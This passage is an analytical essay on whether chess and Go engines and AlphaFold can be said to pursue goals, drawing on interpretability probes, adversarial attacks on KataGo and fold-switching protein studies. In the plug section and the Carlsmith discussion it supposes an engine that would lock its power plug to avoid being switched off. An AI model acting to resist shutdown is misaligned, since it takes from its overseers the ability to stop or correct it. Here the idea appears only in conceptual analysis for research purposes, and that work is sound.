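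In all these engines, the aim of winning is partly in the search and partly in the estimates. The noughts-and-crosses player could follow every line to its end, so it adapted as soon as someone reversed the rules. If we changed Stockfish's rules so that the side that gets checkmated wins, it could still find a short forced win. In other positions it would still value extra queens, because its estimates come from ordinary chess, and it would play badly until someone retrained the network.

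### One position, and the plug

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White has only one winning move. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

An observer who knows only the rules of chess can list White's legal moves, usually about thirty, but can't predict which one White will make. A rule of thumb such as "don't give away a knight" counts against the right move. An observer who assumes that White wants to win, and who can see the mate, will predict the knight move with near certainty. If the rook were removed, the same observer would predict that White will probably keep the knight, since giving it up would no longer lead to that mate. The engine's code also determines the move, but predicting it from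 the code would require carrying out the search.

Describing the engine as trying to win helps even an observer who can't find the mate. If a strong engine gives away a knight for no visible reason, the observer should still expect it to win, even without being able to predict its moves.

Suppose someone reaches for the computer's plug when the engine is one move from checkmate. A human player would object or hurry to finish the game. The engine will do neither, because its search includes only arrangements of pieces and chess moves, with no branch in which the computer loses power. For the same reason, it won't look for weaker opponents or try to get a faster machine, though either would help it win more games.

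Search itself doesn't confine an engine's goal to the board. If a programmer added "the operator pulls the plug" to the opponent's possible moves, scored it as a loss, and gave the engine a move that locked the plug in place, the same search procedure would lock the plug whenever that raised the engine's estimated chance of winning. So to predict how an engine will respond to an attempt to switch it off, we need to know what its world model covers as well as that its goal is to win.

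### What counts as planning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wants to identify the systems that arguments about power-seeking could apply to, and he starts from what he calls agentic planning. A system does this if it uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. His example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. We usually explain this by saying that the traveller has some idea of what various actions would lead to, and chooses actions whose results rate highly by some criteria.

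People disagree about whether human brains really plan with a model. Carlsmith says they do something "close enough" for us to predict behaviour, at least sometimes, as if they did. He applies the same standard to machines. If a system's workings resemble planning with a model closely enough to support the same predictions, he will describe it as planning.

This standard omits much that other definitions require. The system needs no explicit formula for its objective, and we need not find it helpful to describe it as maximising expected utility. It may plan in some circumstances and act on reflex in others, as people do when they pull a hand off a hot stove. Its objectives can be complicated, short-term or changeable. It can consist of many parts, none of which plans. It doesn't have to keep learning after training or have any goals between tasks, so a chess engine isn't ruled out for doing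 nothing until somebody starts a game. Carlsmith doesn't assume that outsiders can easily tell whether a system is planning.

On his account, AlphaZero is an agentic planner, as are the earlier Go program AlphaGo and MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and plans with it. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps and randomly twitching robots. He leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with complex, flexible, long-term strategies. He doesn't know whether anything in it comes close to representing the distant results of its actions and using them to choose what to do.

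Carlsmith then adds a separate condition, strategic awareness. A planner has it if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world, and if it uses those models to plan. Roughly, it could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board, so it can be a planner in the full sense even though its plans take no account of being turned off.

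Richard Ngo, who distinguished design objectives from a system's own goals, breaks agency down differently. He lists six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes;
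- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away in space and time;
- coherence, or being unified in carrying out the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or adapting its plans when circumstances change.

By these criteria, an engine like AlphaZero would rate highly for planning and for choosing by outcomes, as long as the outcomes are results of games. It revises its plan after every move. But it has no self-awareness, since its search doesn't represent the machine it runs on, and it considers nothing beyond the current game. It would need both self-awareness and a wider scope to try to avoid being unplugged. A single yes or no about whether the engine has a goal would hide these differences.

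Ngo thinks AlphaStar probably has what Dennett calls competence without comprehension, meaning that it can do well at its design objective without understanding what that objective is or how its actions serve it. He suspects the same of OpenAI Five. Ngo and Carlsmith both think the answer for AlphaStar depends on what happens inside the program, but only Ngo offers a guess.

Orseau and colleagues disagree more deeply with both of them, since they would describe AlphaGo's policy network as having a goal even when it runs alone and only reacts to the position. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith's verdict, which was about the complete program, including its search. But Carlsmith would want to know whether the network does something close to planning, which doesn't matter to Orseau and colleagues.

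The "close enough" standard has a weakness, because a system may be close enough to a planner for some predictions and not for others. A network that has learned from the results of extensive planning might play like a planner in ordinary games but not in strange ones. Carlsmith could reply that his standard can be applied to one kind of situation at a time, since he already allows that a system may plan only in some circumstances. Researchers can then test where the standard is met by removing the search from a chess program and checking which predictions still hold.

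### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues built such a program. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The largest version had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To play, the program scores each legal move once, without working out the opponent's replies, and picks the move with the highest score.

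It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs on the site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network can't have got this far by memorising positions. Only 1.33% of the positions in a set of 10,000 puzzles had appeared in its training data, and it solved 95.4% of the puzzles, which meant finding the whole sequence of moves. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament with other engines, some of them with and without their search:

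| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| AlphaZero, policy network | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | – | 2711 | – | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, gains 566 rating points when it can search. By the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage scores about 96% against the weaker player. So Orseau and colleagues are right that we can predict a lot about a system that only reacts by assuming it has a goal, but that assumption lets us predict the searching engine better.

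The goal description misses that the transformer may not carry a winning plan through. In a game against a person, a small version of the program could force checkmate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another, and it played the slower one. A player who wants to win might do that too, but would then finish the plan. The program can instead switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network learned to rate quick and slow routes alike, and it has no memory of the route it chose a move earlier. As a patch, when the program scored all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, they let Stockfish choose among them.

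We wouldn't expect this wandering from "It wants to win," but we would from "It picks the move with the highest predicted win percentage," once we know how the program's makers recorded the mates. The second description is about as short and also explains the strong play, so it is better for this program.

Chess960 is a harder test because it shuffles the pieces on each side's back row before the game starts, which makes memorised openings useless but keeps the aim and nearly all the rules. If "it wants to win" described everything that mattered, the change should do little harm beyond the opening. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the largest transformer drops from grandmaster level to something closer to amateur level. People also lose their opening knowledge in Chess960, but a drop this large suggests that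 much of the network's skill depended on familiar arrangements of pieces.

To find the cause, Lomasov and colleagues collected 240 Chess960 positions, forty for each of six ideas that chess players use, such as controlling the centre. Then they trained probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. Probes trained on standard chess recognised a well-placed knight outpost 83.6% of the time in standard positions and 72.4% of the time in Chess960.

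Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than understanding, but their results are less dramatic than that. They report drops of 10–20%, but across all six ideas and three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points. Even in standard chess, the probes were less accurate in the network's deeper layers, which are nearest to its choice of move. A network could play well without sorting positions by human ideas, so we learn little about whether it can find good moves when a probe fails to find those ideas.

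In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found evidence on the other side. They trained their own transformer of the same size and gave it positions very unlike those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles, though Chess960 was again more difficult. These networks have clearly learned something more general than a table of positions, and a goal description applies to them somewhat beyond their training, though not as far as it would for a player who could work everything out afresh.

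### Looking ahead inside the network

A program without a search procedure might still look ahead if its network has learned to do so within a single calculation. Jenner and colleagues tested this in Leela's policy network, with its external search switched off. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and passes information between them through 15 layers, so researchers can examine what information it stores for each square.

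The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version of it did not. They changed each position slightly, in a way that altered Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela's network on the original puzzle, but replaced its activity on one square, in one layer, with its activity from the altered position. If the right move became much less likely, that square must have held information the network needed.

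In the knight puzzle, the surprising square is h4, where the rook will give mate two moves later. Replacing the tenth layer's activity on the square of that later move cut the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one the first move goes to, the most important of the other squares had an average effect of only 0.55.

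Jenner and colleagues also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. They set to zero the single number that governs this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, which would lower a 50% probability to 18%. A simple probe could also read the player's move after next from the network with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random connection strengths, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

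Together these results are strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in this kind of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult positions and make no claim about ordinary ones. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent replied by moving to the square the first move had gone to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. They also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a real search would.

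Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly between positions. Carlsmith's standard allows for a system like this, which plans in some circumstances. Nobody could see that planning from outside, because a network that looks ahead within one calculation appears just as reactive as one that doesn't.

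The plan may not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead fails there or works normally and is overridden. It argues that the look-ahead works but that learned preferences for certain moves override it. If that is right, someone could find real planning inside a network and still predict the wrong move by assuming that the network acts on the plan.

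The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied also had a head start, because it was trained to imitate the results of an earlier Leela's search. Researchers have separately studied, in simpler games, whether networks develop look-ahead without search results to imitate.

### How KataGo loses

Saying that an engine "wants to win" should be most reliable for engines that search and play far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one such Go engine. The program learned as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and, when searching, used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It couldn't see or change KataGo's connection strengths, and during a game it could only place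 stones or pass.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game then ended with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker.

The new attacker found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting at which one move can take over an hour on a good home computer.

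The attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. Its trick does not require inhuman precision, since one of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

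KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at every turn, so Wang and colleagues could see where its estimates were wrong. In games it lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the attack was under way. The updated program soon beat the original attacker almost every time. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

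Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of training against an attacker that kept adapting. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network. KataGo's networks build up their view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and its developer had suggested that this might teach them a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which doesn't work from local patches in this way, and got it to the level of top human players. None of the defences held:

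| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, to December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adapting attacker | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
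| Nine rounds against an adapting attacker | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against an adapting attacker | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks require more compute, and defending against any one fixed attacker took little. But a new attacker could usually find another variation using a fraction of the compute used to train the defender. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that trains only against an opponent with the same blind spot gets little training that would correct it.

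### Wanting to win and misreading the board

The natural explanation is that KataGo has the goal of winning but misjudges the board. We could defend any goal description by blaming bad moves on ignorance, but here we can check that explanation independently. KataGo's own estimate rated the position as nearly won when a beginner could have seen the danger. Its search uses these estimates to choose moves, so a wrong estimate leads to a bad move without any change of goal. Extra search corrects some of the estimates and also makes KataGo lose less often, as we would expect if wrong estimates caused the losses.

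Other goals fit KataGo's play less well. If its goal were to lose, or if it ranked building rings above winning, we would expect it to lose to ordinary strong players too, but it doesn't.

Yet this explanation has to drop an important assumption of Dennett's method, that an agent knows what it has had the chance to learn. KataGo receives the whole board as input and has the rules in its program, so an observer following the method would have assumed that it recognized the danger to the ring and predicted that it would save the stones. The observer would have needed to know about the blind spot already to predict the blunder.

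The false belief is also hard to state. "It thinks that rings are safe" fits the original KataGo fairly well. But after the extra training, KataGo could handle the rings it had practised on and still failed against others that differed in size or in the stones inside them. These differences seem slight to people and don't make the attack much harder for a person to answer. To keep describing the defended program as a sensible player with mistaken beliefs, we would have to add a new mistake for each variation. When a description has to keep growing like this, it is usually a sign that the goal no longer helps us predict what the program will do.

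The misreading explanation fits the attack without a ring least well. KataGo gives the attacker two stones for nothing and can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. Overlooking the rule doesn't seem to explain the move, since KataGo's network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids, and Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even if the rule hadn't applied. No simple false belief makes the move sensible. It looks more like a mistake that the network tends to make and a shallow search fails to catch, and the attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more.

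"It wants to win but misreads the board" still explains the original ring attack, but it explains the later attacks less and less well. Predicting KataGo's weakness also required knowing how it had learned. Someone who knew that it had practised only against itself could have guessed that it would be weak in positions that rarely arise in such games, though not which positions those were. Someone who relied on the goal and on KataGo's superhuman record would have predicted that it would win all 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, and would have been wrong about 973 of them.

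## AlphaFold: does a protein-structure predictor pursue anything?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a family of neural networks from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Either of two simple goals could explain why it does this so well, and unusual proteins let us test which one explains its predictions better.

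### From a sequence to a shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version, AlphaFold 2. It takes in a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, the known shapes of a few relatives, called templates. The alignment helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, since a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other.

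The first part of the network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it through 48 blocks. The distances between any three points have to be consistent, so the blocks update each pair's entry partly from the entries for the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. The second part turns the table into coordinates. Every amino acid starts as a separate piece at the same point, then moves and rotates into place. The network passes its result back through itself three more times, then returns the positions of all atoms except hydrogen, with estimates of their accuracy.

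DeepMind trained the network on shapes from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that experimenters have determined. The main training error was

error = average over k and i of min(d(k, i), cap)

where d(k, i) is the distance between the predicted and the true position of atom i after lining up the two structures at amino acid k. The cap stops a few very bad atoms from dominating. Other terms rewarded the network for predicting distances, filling in hidden parts of the alignment and estimating its own accuracy, and a late stage of training penalised impossible geometry. None of these terms was the protein's energy. In a 2020 blind test on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8.

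AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules that bind to proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes training it to recover true coordinates from versions blurred with random noise. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. It normally produces 25 candidates and returns the one that ranks highest on its own confidence estimates, after penalties for overlapping atoms.

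A chess engine's move affects the positions it will face later, and the engine chooses the move on that basis. AlphaFold has no such sequence of actions, because its prediction for one protein doesn't affect which protein someone asks about next. AlphaFold 3 does choose among candidate structures, but it picks the one most likely to be accurate, without estimating what will happen once someone reads the prediction.

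### Two goals it might have

Proteins generally fold into the shape with the lowest free energy, so perhaps AlphaFold's goal is to find that shape. Or perhaps its goal is to match the structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), on which it was trained. For most proteins, both goals would lead to the same prediction, because the structures in the PDB are mostly low-energy ones.

The two goals would lead to different predictions for unfamiliar proteins. If AlphaFold sought low energy, its prediction should change whenever the chemistry changes enough to affect the protein's shape, even for a protein unlike any in the archive. It should also predict the more stable shape when a protein has two possible ones. If AlphaFold sought to match the archive, it should predict the kind of shape recorded for similar proteins, even when the new protein wouldn't hold that shape.

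Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold 2 can't take a haem group as input, yet Jumper and colleagues report that it predicts such proteins accurately. It also arranged one protein's atoms correctly around a zinc ion that was missing from its input. We would expect a system that matches structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) to leave room for a missing partner, because the archived structures include it. We would have no reason to expect this from a system that minimised the energy of the protein alone. Jumper and colleagues likewise describe the network as trained to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure".

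AlphaFold 3 errs in the opposite direction on cereblon, a protein that is open on its own and closes around certain drugs. The model can take the drug as input, but it predicts the closed shape with or without it. This counts against the energy goal. It is weaker evidence about the goal of matching the archive, since experimenters have recorded both shapes.

### Recognising a good shape

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022) provides the best evidence for the energy goal. In it, Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function but can't search the whole space of shapes with it. On this account, the network uses the alignment to find the approximate location of the lowest-energy shape, and the later layers reduce the energy from there.

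To test this, they took the alignment away. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and a candidate shape as a template, with the template's own sequence hidden so that the network couldn't simply compare the two. Then they scored the candidate with

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(candidate, output)

The first two terms are AlphaFold's confidence in its output, for each amino acid and overall. The third measures how similar the output is to the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

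They tried this on 133 proteins with thousands of candidate shapes each. The rank correlation between the score and the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed, physics-based energy function. AlphaFold could score candidate shapes well even though its own predictions, made without an alignment or a template, were poor, with an average similarity to the true shape of only 0.408.

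This is strong evidence that the network does more than look up relatives. But it doesn't distinguish between the two goals, because the true shapes in the test were experimental structures. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that is best near a protein's natural shape and broadly tracks how likely the protein is to adopt a given shape. They say they don't mean literal thermodynamic energy. A function that measured resemblance to the archive could also fit their definition.

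### Proteins with two shapes

Fold-switching proteins separate the goals better. Part of such a protein can refold into a quite different structure, for instance when it binds a partner. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 of these proteins. Most or all were probably in AlphaFold's training data in both shapes. Using several versions of AlphaFold and several sampling methods, they generated over 280,000 predictions. For 32 of the 92 proteins (35%), at least one prediction matched each shape. They then made about as many predictions for seven proteins outside the training data and succeeded for one.

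Chakravarty and colleagues argue that a system that had learned protein energetics would find both shapes. That requirement seems too strict for the goal we are testing, since a system looking only for the lowest-energy shape would return just one.

Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with the energy goal. They gave AlphaFold 2 both shapes of 76 fold switchers as templates and scored them by Roney and Ovchinnikov's method. The network only had to rank the two shapes, not find them, but it ranked the more stable one higher just 50% of the time, no better than chance. The energy goal predicts a much higher rate. A result near chance is unsurprising if AlphaFold matches the archive, because the archive contains both shapes.

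The two sets of results are compatible if AlphaFold's learned energy function is accurate only close to known shapes. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* supports a similar view. It found that AlphaFold's scores rise and fall with the measured strength of binding to LC8, a protein with many partners, but concluded that AlphaFold's energy function probably resembles the natural one only near the energy minima. Such a function could show which changes in shape lead toward a nearby minimum, but not which of two minima has the lower energy.

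AlphaFold may instead be reproducing archived structures, as its predictions for a bacterial protein called RfaH suggest. One end of RfaH is a bundle of helices while the protein is inactive and refolds into a sheet when it becomes active. When experimenters produce that end by itself, it forms the sheet. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of that end alone, without an alignment, and all 25 predictions were helices. Roney and Ovchinnikov could reply that the network can't search properly without an alignment, but a failed search should give a poor or variable answer, and every prediction had the archived shape of the inactive protein.

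The network can extend what it has learned to many new shapes, but has trouble when a protein folds quite differently from its relatives. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that had no close relative in the training data, and the median error was only 1.46 ångströms. Bryant and Noé trained a similar network, Cfold, on an archive that left out the second shape of every protein with two. According to *Memorization Bias Impacts Modeling of Alternative Conformational States*, Cfold accurately predicted more than half of the missing shapes, and on the rest it tended to predict the shape it had trained on. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested Cfold on fold switchers. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), Cfold failed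 systematically when the second shape was missing from its training data.

### Binding sites that no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, damaged the places where small molecules attach to proteins and checked whether the programs' predictions changed. They tested AlphaFold 3 and the similar programs RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that holds the energy-carrying molecule ATP in a pocket. They replaced, in three different ways, the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, and ran physical simulations to see whether the ATP would stay in the pocket.

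| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All kept ATP in place |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Two kept ATP fully in the pocket; two shifted it but stayed close |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All kept ATP in the pocket |

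The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay bound anyway. The other two changes should have driven it out completely. Some predictions even had overlapping atoms. When Masters and colleagues repeated the changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes, it left the small molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

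They also changed the small molecule instead of the protein. They replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule part of the way out once it had all three. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it. In another test, they added methyl groups to a sugar to stop it binding. In simulation, the sugar was bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. Chai-1 moved it out after the first, while Boltz-1 still placed it near its original position after the last. The programs have evidently learned some chemistry, but their predictions don't follow the energy closely.

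If we defend the energy goal as we defended KataGo's, by saying that AlphaFold seeks low energy but had misleading evidence, we can explain only some of its errors. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few amino acids probably leaves the alignment and templates the same, so most of the programs' input still describes the intact protein. This explains why the ATP stays, but not why atoms overlap, because a program can detect an overlap in its own coordinates without an alignment. Masters and colleagues suggest that the programs may run out of steps before resolving the details. The defence then needs both misleading evidence and an unfinished search, and we still couldn't use it to tell in advance which predictions will go wrong.

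### What a learned regularity predicts

It is more useful to say that AlphaFold returns the shape its training data associate with sequences and alignments like its input than to say only that it has learned a statistical regularity. The latter is true of every trained network, so without more detail it predicts no more than "it maximises some utility function" does.

This predicts that AlphaFold will be less accurate where the data are thin or misleading. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) found that the accuracy of four programs, including AlphaFold 3, depended to a similar degree on how closely the test cases resembled the training data. Boltz-2, a newer program, also estimates how strongly molecules bind. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t)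 Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) reports that Boltz-2 could match or beat a computationally intensive physical calculation at finding drug candidates for one protein, but did worse than simple docking software for another. It did best where the candidates resembled molecules in its training data.

The regularity also predicts particular mistakes. The human protein BCCIP has two versions whose sequences are 80% identical but whose shapes are completely different. Only the β version's shape was available when DeepMind trained AlphaFold. When Chakravarty and colleagues used AlphaFold to predict the α version's shape, 54% of the predictions had the β shape and none had the right one. Experimenters have seen the α version only when it was attached to a partner, so it might take the β shape on its own, but adding the partner to the input didn't improve the predictions. *Proteins with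 alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* describes two more proteins that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong because similar proteins in its training data fold differently.

*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) examined the internals of three related predictors and found that early blocks spread chemical information from the sequence, such as electric charge, into the table of pairs. Later blocks turn this information into distances. When the researchers changed the network's internal activity along the direction that represents charge, the network produced a hairpin, a common fold in which the chain doubles back on itself. The regularities these networks have learned therefore include some general chemistry, not just a list of stored shapes.

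If we assume that AlphaFold's goal is to match the archive, we make nearly the same predictions about shapes as we would from the regularity, and better ones than from the energy goal. Our predictions are worse only if we take matching the archive seriously as a goal. Experimenters use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret X-ray data, so a prediction can influence the structure they later deposit in the PDB. A system that really pursued agreement with the archive might therefore favour answers that experimenters were likely to accept and deposit. AlphaFold's training would not have rewarded this, because the correct structures were already fixed. Matching the archive was AlphaFold's design objective, but we can predict its behaviour without assuming that it pursues that objective.

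### Optimising inside a computation

Parts of AlphaFold do optimise something. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a neural network to predict distances and angles, combined them into a score for any possible protein shape, and adjusted the shape step by step to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that runs a search guided by an explicit objective, so that program qualifies. AlphaFold 2 can finish by minimising a physical energy, which tidies up the bonds but doesn't make the prediction more accurate by the usual measures.

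A pocket calculator can do something similar. To find the square root of 2, it can start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. If a fault changes the 1.5 to 5, the next guesses are 2.7, 1.72, 1.44 and 1.4145, and the calculator soon reaches the right answer. It recovers from interference, as we would expect of something with a goal, but only if the interference is to the number it is working on. The procedure has no step that could respond if somebody took the batteries out.

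A system pursues an outcome when it chooses outputs for their effects, so that it chooses differently when circumstances would make its usual output fail. This differs from optimising inside a computation, which means changing numbers until they score well and ends when the computation does. AlphaFold's internal steps revise a draft of its answer, and none of them depends on what the answer will lead to.

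The strongest objection to this distinction is that a chess engine also only calculates. It changes numbers until it settles on a move, which a person or another program then makes on the board. AlphaFold 2 even has something like a series of moves, because it repeatedly revises its own draft. Jumper and colleagues trained extra outputs to show the draft after each of the 192 blocks in the four passes. For a difficult coronavirus protein, the network "searches and rearranges" parts of the structure for many layers before it settles. If we treat the draft as AlphaFold's environment, "it is trying to improve the structure" predicts what it will do next about as well as "it wants to win" predicts an engine's next move.

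We should accept that the goal description helps us predict the drafts, and that no sharp boundary separates a draft from an environment. But the numbers in the engine's search stand for what would happen after each move, including what the opponent would do, and the engine uses them to compare moves. The numbers in AlphaFold's drafts stand for successive answers to one question about a protein, and AlphaFold doesn't compare the results of giving different answers. Calling the improvement of a draft a goal does no harm, as long as nobody infers that AlphaFold will try to affect anything beyond the draft.

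### Designing proteins with AlphaFold

Protein designers work in the other direction, starting with a shape they want and looking for a sequence that will fold into it. A simple program for this runs in a loop, with a structure predictor as one part. It proposes some sequences, uses the predictor to estimate what shape each would take, keeps those closest to the target, and proposes variations on them.

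Roney and Ovchinnikov built a version around AlphaFold 2. They supplied the target shape as a template and measured how far a sequence was from fitting it with

loss = −Σ log p(target distance between i and j)

where the sum runs over pairs of amino acids i and j, and p is the probability that AlphaFold gives to the distance between them in the target. Their program worked out which changes to the sequence would reduce the loss, made them and repeated the process. On average, 29.1% of the amino acids in the finished sequences were the same as in the natural protein with that shape, which is comparable to what physics-based design methods achieve.

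The loop uses AlphaFold to predict what shape each sequence would fold into if somebody made the protein, and chooses between sequences by the results. It is useful to describe the loop as looking for a sequence that AlphaFold predicts will fold into the target shape. If a chemist forbids one type of amino acid, we can predict that the loop will look for a good sequence without it. If the chemist changes the target, we can predict that it will look for different sequences. AlphaFold itself doesn't look for sequences and only returns a shape for whichever one it gets.

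The same predictor can serve opposite goals. Masters and colleagues mention earlier researchers who searched for small, biologically plausible mutations that would change AlphaFold 2's predicted shape as much as possible. Those researchers were looking for sequences that AlphaFold handles badly, while a designer's loop looks for ones it handles well. AlphaFold does the same job in both, so to know what such a loop will produce, we have to look at the rule that decides which sequences it keeps.

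That rule refers to AlphaFold's score, not to a real protein. Roney and Ovchinnikov's designed sequences scored higher than the natural sequences for the same shapes, although the natural ones are known to fold. We would expect this from a loop that pursues the score, and it doesn't show that the designs would fold better. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* raises the same concern for design. It found that predicted shapes can stay the same when they should physically change, and that confidence scores can fail too.

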